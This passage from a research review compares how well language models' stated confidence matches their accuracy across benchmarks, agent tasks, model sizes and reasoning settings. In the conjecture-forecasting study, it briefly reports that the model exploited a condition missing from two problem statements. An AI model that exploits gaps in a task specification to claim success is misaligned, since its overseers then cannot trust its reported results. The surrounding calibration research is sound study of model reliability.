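When the radius increased from 1 year to 20 years, mean stated confidence rose from 34.2% to 80.5%, while the actual chance rose from 9.6% to 92.0%. Confidence rose by 46 percentage points, too little to match the 82-point rise in the actual chance.

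Michael and colleagues also fitted a line for each model relating overconfidence to question difficulty. A slope of 0 means that stated confidence falls as fast as the chance of success when questions get harder, and a slope of 1 means that it hardly falls at all. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996 and a mean confidence of 80%, so its stated confidence was much the same whether the radius was 1 year or 20. GPT-4o had a slope of 0.60, Claude Sonnet 4 had 0.33 and DeepSeek-R1 had 0.05. The average was 0.17 for the five models that Michael and colleagues classify as reasoning models and 0.73 for the six they classify as chat models.

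Some models may have remembered the life tables, which are public. Michael and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether each reply used specific values from them. It found strong evidence of this in about 71% of the replies from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two models with very flat slopes. The hard-easy effect remained when the researchers kept only replies without such evidence, but this left the strongest models with only a few dozen questions each (45 for DeepSeek-R1, 36 for o3 and 35 for Gemini 2.5 Pro). On its 36 questions, o3's slope rose from 0.19 to 0.41.

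LifeEval results may not fully apply to other tasks. Even a model with perfect life tables can't predict when one person will die, so the test measures how well models estimate the chances of events in the world. In most uses of stated confidence, the answer already exists and the doubt is about whether the model has it right. A model could do well on LifeEval through careful arithmetic and still state high confidence in a wrong date for the Suez Canal.

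### How a noisy signal produces the hard-easy effect

The hard-easy effect is a pattern of overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones. Michael and colleagues favour a simpler explanation than a bias, one that psychologists had already proposed for people. On this account, confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, so it changes less with difficulty than accuracy does, and this is enough to produce the pattern.

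The extreme case is the perfectly calibrated Model A from the earlier worked example, which states 0.70 on all ten questions. Suppose five of the questions are easy and the model gets all of them right, while the other five are hard and it gets two right. It is then underconfident by 0.30 on the easy half and overconfident by 0.30 on the hard half, because its confidence doesn't respond to difficulty.

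Most models fall between this extreme and a perfect response. Let $q$ be the true chance that a model's answer to a question is right, and let $\bar q$ be the average of $q$ over all the questions. Suppose the model has only a noisy impression of $q$, which equals $q$ plus a random error. The sensible thing to do with a noisy impression is to pull it towards the average. An impression of "almost certain" comes partly from questions that really are almost certain and partly from harder questions on which the error happened to be positive. If both $q$ and the error follow roughly bell-shaped distributions, the best estimate is

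$$c = \bar q + b\,(\text{impression} - \bar q), \qquad b = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(q)}{\operatorname{Var}(q) + \operatorname{Var}(\text{error})}$$

The factor $b$ is 1 if there is no noise and approaches 0 as the noise grows. Averaging over all questions with the same true chance $q$, the overconfidence is

$$E[c \mid q] - q = (1-b)(\bar q - q)$$

This is positive for questions harder than average and negative for easier ones. With $\bar q = 0.7$ and $b = 0.5$, average confidence is 0.55 on questions with a true chance of 0.4 and 0.80 on questions with a true chance of 0.9. A model that states $c$ is still calibrated, because $c$ is by construction the average true chance of the questions that get that number. A perfectly calibrated model can therefore show a hard-easy effect, and adjusting the stated numbers cannot remove it without better information about which questions are hard.

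The formula also suggests why a model can be overconfident across a whole test. Without information about the test's difficulty, the model can pull its estimates only towards the level of difficulty it is used to. If the test is harder than that, most of its estimates will be too high. Michael and colleagues accept that the difficulty of the questions they chose accounts for part of the overconfidence they found.

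Noise doesn't explain everything in their data. If a model pulled its estimates towards the true average for LifeEval, its errors would cancel over the whole test, but mean confidence was 7 points higher than the mean chance of success. It is also unclear where the noise would come from, since the prompt states the radius (such as "within 1 year"), which is the most important fact about the question's difficulty. Claude Haiku 3 appears to have ignored the radius, and its stated confidence looks more like a habit of giving about 80% than a noisy impression of difficulty.

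### Open conjectures that the model chose itself

Research mathematics is much harder than any of these question sets. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra solved nine of 87 open problems after stating a mean chance of success of 0.617. How strongly this suggests overconfidence depends on where the problems came from.

In August 2026, Khaitan and colleagues asked the model for 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a field that uses differential equations to study curved shapes. The model had to believe it had at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving each one, and it then stated a probability for each, from 0.50 to 0.99. It worked on them until 1 September, using web search, numerical computation and several parallel instances. The researchers had all the solutions checked in Lean, a program that verifies formal proofs, though some of the proofs assume geometric facts because Lean's library doesn't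 contain them yet.

Khaitan and colleagues excluded 13 problems. Eight had solutions before the model gave its forecasts, two had a condition missing from the written version, which the model exploited, and three didn't pose a clear true-or-false question. The exclusions make little difference, since counting all 100 problems gives 13 successes and a mean forecast of 0.624.

| Stated chance | Problems | Mean stated chance | Share solved |
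|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 0.048 |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 0.053 |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 0.176 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 0.375 |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0.000 |

If the forecasts had been accurate, the model would have solved about 54 problems. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have received by always stating 0.50. Khaitan and colleagues found that the model often mistook a promising reduction of a problem for a proof. For example, it reduced the only problem to which it gave 0.90 to a set of inequalities that it couldn't prove.

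The 0.50 floor accounts for most of the gap. The mean stated chance could not be lower than 0.50, and the success rate was 0.103, so the model's overconfidence had to be at least about 0.40. It was 0.51. The request for 100 problems may have added to this. If the model could think of only 30 problems that deserved a 50% chance, it had to overstate its chances on the other 70 to complete the list. The 42 stated chances between 0.50 and 0.59 have a mean of 0.525, close to the minimum, which would be expected if the model was filling a quota but doesn't prove that it was.

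The experiment shows that the model's forecasts above 0.50 were far too high, even though the model chose the problems itself. If its forecasts were calibrated, it would solve 60% of the problems it put at 0.60, and discarding everything below 0.50 wouldn't change that. The experiment doesn't show how accurate its forecasts would be on open conjectures in general. The model may give thousands of them a 2% chance and be about right. Choosing the problems with the highest forecasts also tends to select the ones the model overestimates most, so the average error over all open problems in the field is probably smaller than 0.51.

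The evidence that the forecasts ranked the problems well is weaker than the AUROC of 0.714 suggests. The model solved four of the 17 problems it rated at 0.75 or above and five of the other 70. But several of these successes are related, since one argument solved two linked problems and another solved three. When the paper's appendix resamples related problems together, on a slightly larger set of 92, the 95% interval for AUROC is 0.407 to 0.906, which includes chance (0.5). The model may also have spent more effort on problems it rated highly, which would improve the ranking even if the model could not predict which problems it would solve. On the other hand, the problems might well have been easier to rank if the list had included some rated at 2%.

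### Agents that forecast their own success

An agent is a model that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a command line. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked three models to forecast their own success as agents on two collections of command-line tasks, such as repairing software, configuring systems and processing data. The collections are TBLite, which has 100 tasks, and Terminal-Bench 2.1, which has 89 harder ones.

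Suvarna and colleagues gave each model only the description of a task and asked for the probability that it would complete the task. They averaged five replies per task, then ran the model on the task up to 32 times so they could compare each forecast with a success rate instead of a single success or failure.

| Model | TBLite: success (%) | TBLite: overconfidence (points) | Terminal-Bench: success (%) | Terminal-Bench: overconfidence (points) |
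|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 72.8 | 13 | 62.3 | 15 |
| Tmax-9B | 55.1 | 22 | 31.5 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.0 | 38 | 21.6 | 41 |

All three models were overconfident on both collections, but the hard-easy effect between the collections is small. Tmax-9B's success rate fell by about 24 points on the harder tasks, and its mean forecast fell by about 22. On LifeEval, stated confidence changed only about half as much as the actual chance. On average, each model's forecasts for terminal tasks seem too high by a roughly constant amount. One possible reason is that a task's description conveys its difficulty fairly well. Another is that averaging five replies removes some of the noise.

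Forecasts for individual tasks can still be badly wrong. Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-5.2 both forecast an 88% chance of completing a task called token-auth-websocket. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts (81%), while Qwen3.5-9B succeeded in none. On another task, Qwen3.5-9B forecast an 18% chance and succeeded once in 32 attempts, so it does sometimes give a low forecast for a task it usually fails.

On TBLite, GLM-5.2's Brier score was 0.21 and those of the smaller models were between 0.30 and 0.40. If each model had instead stated its own average success rate as its confidence on every task, the scores would have been about 0.20 for GLM-5.2, 0.25 for Tmax-9B and 0.24 for Qwen3.5-9B, all at least slightly better. In Murphy's decomposition, this means that miscalibration raised the scores by more than distinguishing easy tasks from hard ones lowered them. Nobody knows the success rate on a new collection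 of tasks in advance, but a user who has run an agent on similar tasks could use its past success rate instead of its forecast.

Suvarna and colleagues also tested confidence after the attempt. They gave each model a log of a finished attempt and asked for a score between 0 and 1, where 1 meant the attempt had certainly completed the task. Each model scored 32 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B at each task, and the researchers selected the attempt with the highest score. On TBLite, a randomly selected attempt would have succeeded 42.0% of the time. Selecting by Qwen3.5-9B's scores for its own attempts raised this to 54.2%, and selecting by GLM-5.2's scores raised it to 64.6%. A perfect judge would have reached 85.0%.

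These scores helped identify which attempts had worked, even when they were far from the actual success rate. On one task where only one of 32 attempts had succeeded, Qwen3.5-9B scored 31 as successes. Picking the attempt it scored highest gave a correct solution only 3% of the time, no better than chance, so the ranking was useless on some tasks despite the average improvement.

### Humanity's Last Exam

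The most widely published calibration figures come from Humanity's Last Exam, a test on which models do badly by design. Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety released it in 2025, with 2,500 difficult academic questions from nearly 1,000 experts. Models give an answer and state how confident they are in it, and another model, o3-mini, marks the answer against a key.

The leaderboard for Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* reports a root-mean-square calibration error. This is similar to ECE, but it squares the gap in each group before averaging, then takes the square root of the average. Large gaps therefore count for more, and the result is never lower than the ECE for the same groups. When the test came out, all the models had an accuracy below 10% and a calibration error above 80 points. By August 2025, the best accuracy on the leaderboard was 25.3%, with a calibration error of 50 points.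 In November 2026, the leading model had an accuracy of 54.8% and a calibration error of 39 points.

Calibration error can fall because accuracy rises, without any change in stated confidence. A model that states 94% for every answer has a calibration error of 89 when it gets 5% right and 39 when it gets 55% right. The leading model's error is also 39, so the lower error doesn't by itself show that models have become better calibrated.

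Adding a model's accuracy to its calibration error gives an upper limit on its mean stated confidence, because the root-mean-square error can't be smaller than the overall gap. The Wikipedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* supplies the names for some of the rows on the leaderboard:

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error (points) | Highest possible mean confidence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4 | 51 | 97 |
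| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3 | 38 | 82 |
| Muse Spark | 40.6 | 50 | 91 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2 | 47 | 83 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4 | 67 | 91 |
| GLM 4.5 | 8.3 | 79 | 87 |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 4.5 | 77 | 82 |

The upper limit on mean confidence is between 82% and 97% for all of these models, although their accuracy ranges from under 5% to over 46%. Mean confidence could be lower than the limit, but there is little sign that it has followed accuracy. A few models are better calibrated. One has an accuracy of 46.5%, almost the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's, but a calibration error of only 20, so its mean confidence was no higher than about 67%. As early as August 2025, another had an accuracy of 20.3% and an error of 34. Calibration on very hard questions can therefore improve separately from accuracy, but it hasn't done so consistently. The leaderboard lists no calibration error for its newest entry,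 Claude Sonnet 5.5.

The organisers' choice of questions exaggerates overconfidence, because a question with an exact answer could enter the exam only if several leading models got it wrong. Choosing questions that a model got wrong makes any model look overconfident. If a perfectly calibrated model answers 100 questions at 80% confidence, it gets 80 right, but on the 20 it gets wrong, its mean confidence is still 80% and its accuracy is zero. This distorts the measurement more than the selection in the conjecture study does. There, the model chose problems by its own forecasts before anyone knew the outcomes, and choosing by stated confidence leaves a calibrated model calibrated. The exam's exaggeration should be strongest for the models that the organisers used as filters, and weaker for newer models to the extent that they make different mistakes.

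Errors in the answer key also raise the measured calibration error, because a model that is confident and right is then marked as confident and wrong. Scale Labs acknowledges a "noise ceiling" on the original questions, and a corrected version called HLE-Rolling has been in progress for a year. High calibration errors on this exam are good evidence that models fail to recognise questions they are likely to get wrong, but they are a poor guide to how far off a stated confidence of 90% is on ordinary questions.

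### Comparing confidence across tasks

Stated confidence often ranks answers better than chance within one kind of task. On LifeEval, its correlation with the actual chance of success averaged 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the others. The ranking can fail across different kinds of question. In Michael and colleagues' results, GPT-4o had a mean confidence of 86% on the logic puzzles but got 36% right, while on the reading questions it had a mean confidence of 79% and got 93% right. Both Llama models were also more confident on the puzzles, where they did far worse.

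If a summary combined both kinds of answer and included a note to check the least confident ones first, a reader of GPT-4o's work would start with the reading questions. Applying the same correction to every answer wouldn't help. Raising confidence by 12 points, the average correction the reading passages need, would increase overconfidence on the logic puzzles from 25 points to about 38. To interpret a stated confidence of 0.8, a reader needs to know the kind of question and how often the model answers that kind correctly.

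## The effect of model size and reasoning effort

Larger models, and models that reason for longer before answering, get more questions right, but their stated confidence doesn't necessarily improve as well. The idea that size helps dates from 2022, when Kadavath and colleagues found that larger models give better-calibrated estimates of their own correctness. Those estimates were token probabilities, so the finding doesn't automatically apply to stated confidence.

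### Models from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters

Model size usually means the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) tested eleven open models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with between 0.5 billion (0.5B) and 14 billion (14B) parameters. Each model answered 1,271 school science questions from ARC-Challenge and 617 questions from TruthfulQA, where the wrong options reflect common misconceptions. The models were asked to give the letter of an option and their confidence as a whole number.

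The Qwen2.5 models cover the widest range of sizes:

| Size | ARC: accuracy (%) | ARC: ECE | ARC: AUROC | TruthfulQA: accuracy (%) | TruthfulQA: ECE | TruthfulQA: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 33.7 | 0.497 | 0.522 | 22.4 | 0.631 | 0.477 |
| 1.5B | 66.5 | 0.210 | 0.492 | 42.9 | 0.412 | 0.495 |
| 3B | 75.0 | 0.229 | 0.554 | 59.0 | 0.389 | 0.537 |
| 7B | 87.9 | 0.043 | 0.579 | 69.2 | 0.211 | 0.581 |
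| 14B | 91.8 | 0.023 | 0.655 | 78.5 | 0.129 | 0.629 |

Much of the drop in ECE on ARC, from 0.497 to 0.023, comes from accuracy rising towards a level of confidence that was high from the start, as on Humanity's Last Exam. The drop is therefore weaker evidence that size improves calibration than it seems. The median stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 for every model on both question sets. Models with the same accuracies that always stated 0.90 would have ECEs of 0.56, 0.24, 0.15, 0.02 and 0.02 on ARC, not far from the real ones.

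Xiong and colleagues found in 2023 that most stated confidences were between 80% and 100%. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when the prompt simply asks for a percentage.

Stated confidence isn't completely fixed, though. On ARC, the 3B Qwen model's accuracy was 8.5 points higher than the 1.5B model's, but its ECE was also slightly higher, probably because its stated confidence rose by even more than its accuracy. Between the 3B and 8B Llama models, accuracy on TruthfulQA rose by 9 points and ECE fell by only 0.024. These results don't fit Shen's claim that ECE falls in step with rising accuracy.

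If calibration improves mainly because accuracy rises to match confidence, the improvement should disappear on harder questions. This happened with Gemma3-12B, whose ECE was 0.068 on ARC, where its accuracy was 89.2%, and 0.262 on TruthfulQA, where its accuracy was 67.1%.

Gemma3-12B also shows that a model can have a low ECE while its stated confidence gives almost no indication of which answers are wrong. On ARC it got about 137 of the 1,271 questions wrong, and its AUROC was 0.509, which is practically chance. In this respect it resembles the imaginary Model A, whose confidence was the same for every answer.

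Discrimination improved with size in the Qwen family, where AUROC rose from about 0.5 to between 0.63 and 0.66. In the Llama family, AUROC on ARC stayed between 0.53 and 0.54 at all three sizes. The evidence that larger models are better at recognising their own mistakes therefore comes mostly from Qwen, and even the largest Qwen model discriminates only moderately well.

Shen also looked for confidence cut-offs above which no more than 20% of answers would be wrong, with a statistical guarantee, and found one for only three of the 22 combinations of model and question set. On ARC, Qwen2.5-14B's cut-off kept 99.8% of its answers and reduced the error rate only from 8.2% to 8.1%. The model met the target because it was already accurate, and its stated confidence contributed almost nothing. On TruthfulQA, the cut-off reduced the error rate from 21.5% to 14.2% but kept only 43.6% of the answers.

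A flaw in the test data could easily have distorted the comparison of sizes. In the version of TruthfulQA that Shen started from, the correct option came first in all 817 questions, so a model that always chose the first option would have scored 100%. Shen shuffled the options before testing. Other results from the unshuffled version could make a small model that tends to choose the first option look both accurate and well calibrated.

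### Fifteen commercial models on ConfidenceBench

The commercial models in ConfidenceBench, the test by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, are far more capable. Each of 15 models answered the 200 private multiple-choice questions three times. There were 50 questions in each of four categories:

- spatial reasoning, such as where a marble ends up when someone turns over a mug with a hole in it;
- calculations in which one rounding error leads to a plausible wrong option;
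- the exact word at a given position in a well-known book;
- "unknowable" facts, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day.

Brier scores ranged from 0.103 to 0.367, and five models did worse than the random-guessing baseline of 0.1875. Because the Brier score also depends on accuracy, the table includes the score each participant would have received by giving its overall accuracy as its confidence on every question. The difference shows how much the confidences stated for individual questions helped.

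| | Accuracy (%) | Brier score | Brier score with constant confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7 | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.086 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5 | 0.105 | 0.208 | 0.053 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6 | 0.117 | 0.179 | 0.067 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 70.5 | 0.133 | 0.208 | 0.083 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5 | 0.149 | 0.190 | 0.141 |
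| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.8 | 0.183 | 0.207 | 0.110 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4 | 0.213 | 0.212 | 0.198 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3 | 0.367 | 0.247 | 0.344 |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied on the Brier score. Opus 4.6's individual confidences improved its score by 0.079, compared with 0.040 for Gemini, which made up the difference by answering more questions correctly. Opus 4.6 was slightly underconfident in all four categories, so overconfidence isn't universal among large models.

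ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that the larger model in each generation is better calibrated. (The companies don't publish parameter counts, so "larger" means the higher tier of a product line.) This is true of the Brier score in all five of the Claude and Gemini pairs they compare. By ECE, however, Opus 4.5 did worse than the smaller Sonnet 4.5, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did slightly worse than Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.198 against 0.188). In the GPT-5 family, the smaller Mini and Nano models had better Brier scores than the full model on its low reasoning setting. The advantage of larger models on this test is partly an advantage in accuracy.

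The test may have favored the small GPT-5 models in how it scores refusals. It treats a refusal as a random guess at 25% confidence, for an average penalty of 0.1875, whereas the penalty for a wrong answer at 90% confidence is 0.81. GPT-5 Nano gave no usable answer to 18.7% of the questions. Many of these refusals involved copyrighted books, where a wrong guess would have been likely.

Within the Opus, Sonnet and Gemini Pro lines, every newer version had a better Brier score than the one before. Between Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, the score improved from 0.183 to 0.145 even though accuracy fell by almost 2 points, so the improvement must have come from the stated confidences. The paper's other headline finding is that newer models aren't always better calibrated. Its main example is Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model that was among the newest and had by far the worst score. Comparing it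 with older flagships mixes up the effects of age and size.

Small differences between models mean little with only 200 questions. If the penalties on individual questions have a standard deviation of about 0.2, the average over 200 questions has a standard error of about 0.014. The paper's margins of error don't include this, because they reflect only how much the scores varied between runs on the same questions. The comparison with people is weaker still, since it relies on one volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question.

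The unknowable questions were easier to guess than intended. Models usually stated about 25% confidence on them, which would be right for random guesses among four options, but they answered correctly far more often than that, presumably because some of the correct options were more plausible than the alternatives. The low confidence still helped the models' Brier scores, because it separated a category that they often got wrong from easier ones such as mathematics. Most questions that people ask a model lack such an obvious sign that it can't know the answer.

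### Training models to reason

Reasoning models are language models that have learned to write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, usually through training that rewards correct final answers. Michael and colleagues found that, on LifeEval, these models' confidence followed the chance of success more closely than other models' confidence did. In a more controlled comparison, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025, *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*) paired six reasoning models with non-reasoning versions from the same families, all with about 32 billion parameters, and tested each pair on six question sets. The reasoning model did better on every calibration measure they used in 33 of the 36 comparisons.

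The trivia results are the most informative because reasoning hardly changes accuracy there. Qwen2.5-32B got 71.8% of TriviaQA questions right with an ECE of 0.129, while a version trained on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 got 72.7% right with an ECE of 0.042. On another set of factual questions, GLM's reasoning model was 7 points less accurate than its non-reasoning counterpart, yet had a lower ECE (0.209 against 0.246) and a higher AUROC (0.721 against 0.643). Accuracy rising to match unchanged confidence can't explain that result, because accuracy fell.

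One of the six pairs needs checking because the published results for Qwen3-32B in thinking mode match those for QwQ, a different model, to three decimal places on all six question sets. One set of figures is probably a copying error. Qwen3 can switch its reasoning on and off, so this pair would otherwise be the cleanest comparison. Merdjanovska and colleagues switched Qwen3's reasoning on and off for their classification tasks and saw little change in ECE.

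To find out which parts of the reasoning mattered, Yoon and colleagues removed some of them from the reasoning of the DeepSeek-trained model and asked it again for an answer and a confidence. On TriviaQA the results were:

| Reasoning supplied | Accuracy (%) | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 72.7 | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| Without the part about confidence | 72.2 | 0.063 | 0.763 |
| Without hedges | 72.6 | 0.109 | 0.837 |
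| Without alternatives and backtracking | 73.1 | 0.161 | 0.734 |
| None | 69.7 | 0.150 | 0.689 |

Removing the alternatives hurt calibration the most, leaving the model about as badly calibrated as it was with no reasoning. The edited text supported only one answer, so it was natural for the model to be more confident. Considering alternatives seems to help here in much the same way as asking for several guesses.

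Removing hedges such as "I think" and "maybe", by contrast, raised ECE but improved AUROC, which suggests that hedges lower confidence in general without identifying the wrong answers. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) supports this reading with 15,282 pieces of reasoning from 15 models. Training models to think makes them acknowledge uncertainty more often, but these acknowledgements often don't predict whether the answer is right, and sometimes they occur with right answers less often than chance would suggest.

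The benefit doesn't seem to depend on special training. When Yoon and colleagues showed ordinary models three examples of slow reasoning, GLM-4's ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.150 to 0.029.

The training itself may worsen calibration. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, a model loses nothing by guessing wildly, which *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) describes as an incentive for overconfident guessing. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that this kind of training on mathematics raised Qwen3-8B's calibration error on competition problems from 0.312 to 0.362, although the confidence measured there may not be one the model states in its output.

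These findings are compatible because rewarding only correct answers can make a model too confident, while the same training encourages it to explore alternatives, which can make its confidence more realistic. Yoon and colleagues measured the combined effect, which was positive for models of one size on six question sets. That doesn't guarantee good calibration at every confidence level. In the proof tasks of *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), GPT-5.2's confidence was off by only 0.008 at the highest level, but by 0.5 in its worst group of answers.

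### More reasoning on the same question

Many reasoning models let the user choose how much they reason. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini at low, medium and high effort. On average, more effort improved both accuracy and calibration, but the result depended on whether the extra reasoning helped the models find the answer:

- On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose by 10.8 points between low and high effort, and ECE fell by 5.5 points.
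- On SimpleQA, which asks for obscure facts, accuracy rose only slightly and ECE increased.

This makes sense because reasoning can solve a physics problem but can't supply a date the model never learned. More reasoning about such a date may only produce more arguments for the first guess. On questions the models got wrong at every effort level, o3-mini's stated confidence rose by about 7 points between low and high effort, and Claude's by about 2. Mei and colleagues don't report AUROC, so it isn't clear whether confidence in right answers rose by as much. If it did, the models became more overconfident without getting worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

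Mei and colleagues gave each model's reasoning to a fresh copy of the same model and asked the copy to look for flaws before stating its confidence in the original answer. This improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 but made Claude 3.7 Sonnet more overconfident.

ConfidenceBench provides a similar comparison for GPT-5, with the same underlying model at three settings:

| GPT-5 setting | Accuracy (%) | Brier score | ECE |
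|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 74.9 | 0.141 ± 0.016 | 0.078 ± 0.027 |
| Standard | 76.6 | 0.117 ± 0.006 | 0.067 ± 0.010 |
| High | 75.8 | 0.121 ± 0.010 | 0.076 ± 0.019 |

The figures after ± are standard deviations across the three runs. There is some sign that low effort gives a worse Brier score, but no sign that high effort improves on standard effort. The differences in ECE are well within the variation between runs. Yoon and colleagues also saw no reliable gain when they made models continue past the point where they would have stopped.

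Working through a problem can also make newer models' stated confidence less reliable. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for their confidence before and after solving each problem. Confidence stated afterwards was often better, but on logic problems Sonnet 4.6's ECE rose from 0.341 to 0.472 and its AUROC fell from 0.767 to 0.695. After producing a long argument, the model was more confident and less able to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. No research paper yet seems to have compared stated confidence across sizes or reasoning settings for the models released since mid-2026.

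Some of the most striking claims that reasoning harms calibration come from studies that did not directly measure models' confidence in their own answers. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) found that a larger thinking budget made Gemini 2.5 Flash more overconfident when it guessed how confident climate scientists were in statements from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

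*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) tested five models on 300 yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Kalshi. GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting had an ECE of 0.395, the worst of the five, and Nel concludes that reasoning harms calibration. But the prompt asked for the model's confidence that the answer was "yes", and GPT-5.2 gave a figure above 50% for 299 of the questions. If it had expected "yes" each time, it would have been right on only the roughly 40% of questions that resolved that way, but it was right on 65%. Most likely it stated its confidence in whichever answer it had chosen, and the scoring treated a confident, correct "no" as a bad mistake. Its mean confidence was 80%, so it was overconfident by about 15 points, much less than the ECE suggests. Nel also didn't test GPT-5.2 at a lower reasoning setting, which would be necessary to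 isolate the effect of reasoning.

### Declining to answer

The evidence against reasoning training is stronger for abstention (declining to give a definite answer). *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collects more than 35,000 questions that have no proper answer, for example because they rest on a false premise or omit essential information. A model passes if it says it doesn't know, expresses uncertainty or points out the problem.

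Size made almost no difference to abstention across Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average in two pairs of models, one based on Llama 3.3 70B and the other on Qwen2.5 32B. A larger reasoning budget generally reduced it further, even as accuracy on answerable questions improved. Another language model judged the replies and agreed with human annotators 88% of the time, so small differences are uncertain.

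Two pairs are weak evidence by themselves, but later work supports the same conclusion. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared seven reasoning models with their ordinary versions and also attributed the weaker abstention to reasoning training. In *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025), which tests questions about a robot's surroundings, prompting models to think first slightly helped 2B models but made 8B to 32B models worse.

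A model that answers a question with missing information fails an abstention test, even if it would have stated a confidence of 0.2 when asked. On ConfidenceBench, which required an answer option and a confidence number for every question, most models did state low confidence on the unknowable questions. Asking for a number may therefore lead a model to express doubt it would otherwise leave out, although none of these studies tested abstention and stated confidence on the same questions.

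Kirichenko and colleagues also found that reasoning models often gave a definite final answer after expressing uncertainty in their reasoning. Many products hide or shorten that reasoning, so someone who sees only the final answer has no sign of the doubt, even before anyone summarises the answer.

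## Confidence expressed in words instead of numbers

Users usually don't ask a language model for a confidence figure, and most replies don't contain one. A model asked when the Suez Canal opened might reply "It opened in 1869", "It probably opened in 1869" or "I'm not sure, but it may have been 1869". The only sign of confidence in these replies is the hedge, or the lack of one. To judge the wording, researchers have to decide what it should match and how much certainty each phrase conveys.

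### Accuracy and faithfulness

Researchers hold hedges to two standards. Calibration is the familiar one: answers with "probably" should be right about as often as readers take "probably" to mean. Faithfulness is a match between the wording and the model's own internal uncertainty, whether or not the answer is right. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, defined it through the gap between a model's internal confidence and its decisiveness, meaning how certain its wording sounds. With decisiveness $D$ and internal confidence $C$ both between 0 and 1, the usual score is

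$$\text{faithfulness} = 1 - |D - C|$$

Accuracy doesn't appear in this formula, so a model can be calibrated without being faithful, or the reverse. Suppose readers take "probably" to mean 70%. A model uses the word in 100 answers and gets 70 right, so its hedges are calibrated. But when researchers ask each question ten more times, the model gives the same answer every time, which puts its internal confidence at 1. Its faithfulness is 0.7 because its wording expresses less confidence than that. If it stated every answer with complete certainty, its faithfulness would rise to 1, but it would be overconfident by 30 percentage points.

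Real models can come close to being faithful and wrong. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, tested an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on Humanity's Last Exam. The wording of its reasoning had an average decisiveness of 0.68, and three measures of its internal confidence averaged between 0.65 and 0.73, but only 6.3% of its answers were right. (The averages cover the steps of its reasoning, so they don't show how sure it sounded in its final answers.)

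Readers mostly need calibration. Faithfulness, the match between a model's wording and its internal confidence, is useful to them only if that confidence tracks accuracy. Measuring faithfulness also helps locate a fault. Better wording would help if the model's internal confidence separates right answers from wrong ones and its wording doesn't, but not if the internal confidence is unreliable.

### Turning phrases into numbers

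Both standards require a number for each phrase. The most direct way to get one is to ask people. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, had four language models write answers at five levels of confidence, then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to rate 10,000 of these sentences from 0 to 100 by how confident they sounded. Five people rated each sentence. The paper gives six examples:

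| Sentence | Five ratings | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm positive that the founding year of Pajarito, Boyacá, is 1853." | 85, 88, 90, 92, 95 | 90 |
| "The first meeting between Luce and Graham happened in South Carolina." | 70, 75, 78, 80, 85 | 78 |
| "The general consensus is that Cómbita's founding year is 1586." | 60, 65, 70, 75, 80 | 70 |
| "I would say Zerxus is 6 feet in height." | 55, 60, 62, 65, 70 | 62 |
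| "If I recall correctly, it might have been 26 October 2021." | 45, 50, 55, 60, 65 | 55 |
| "I cannot confirm the specific day, month, and year for that performance." | 25, 30, 35, 40, 45 | 35 |

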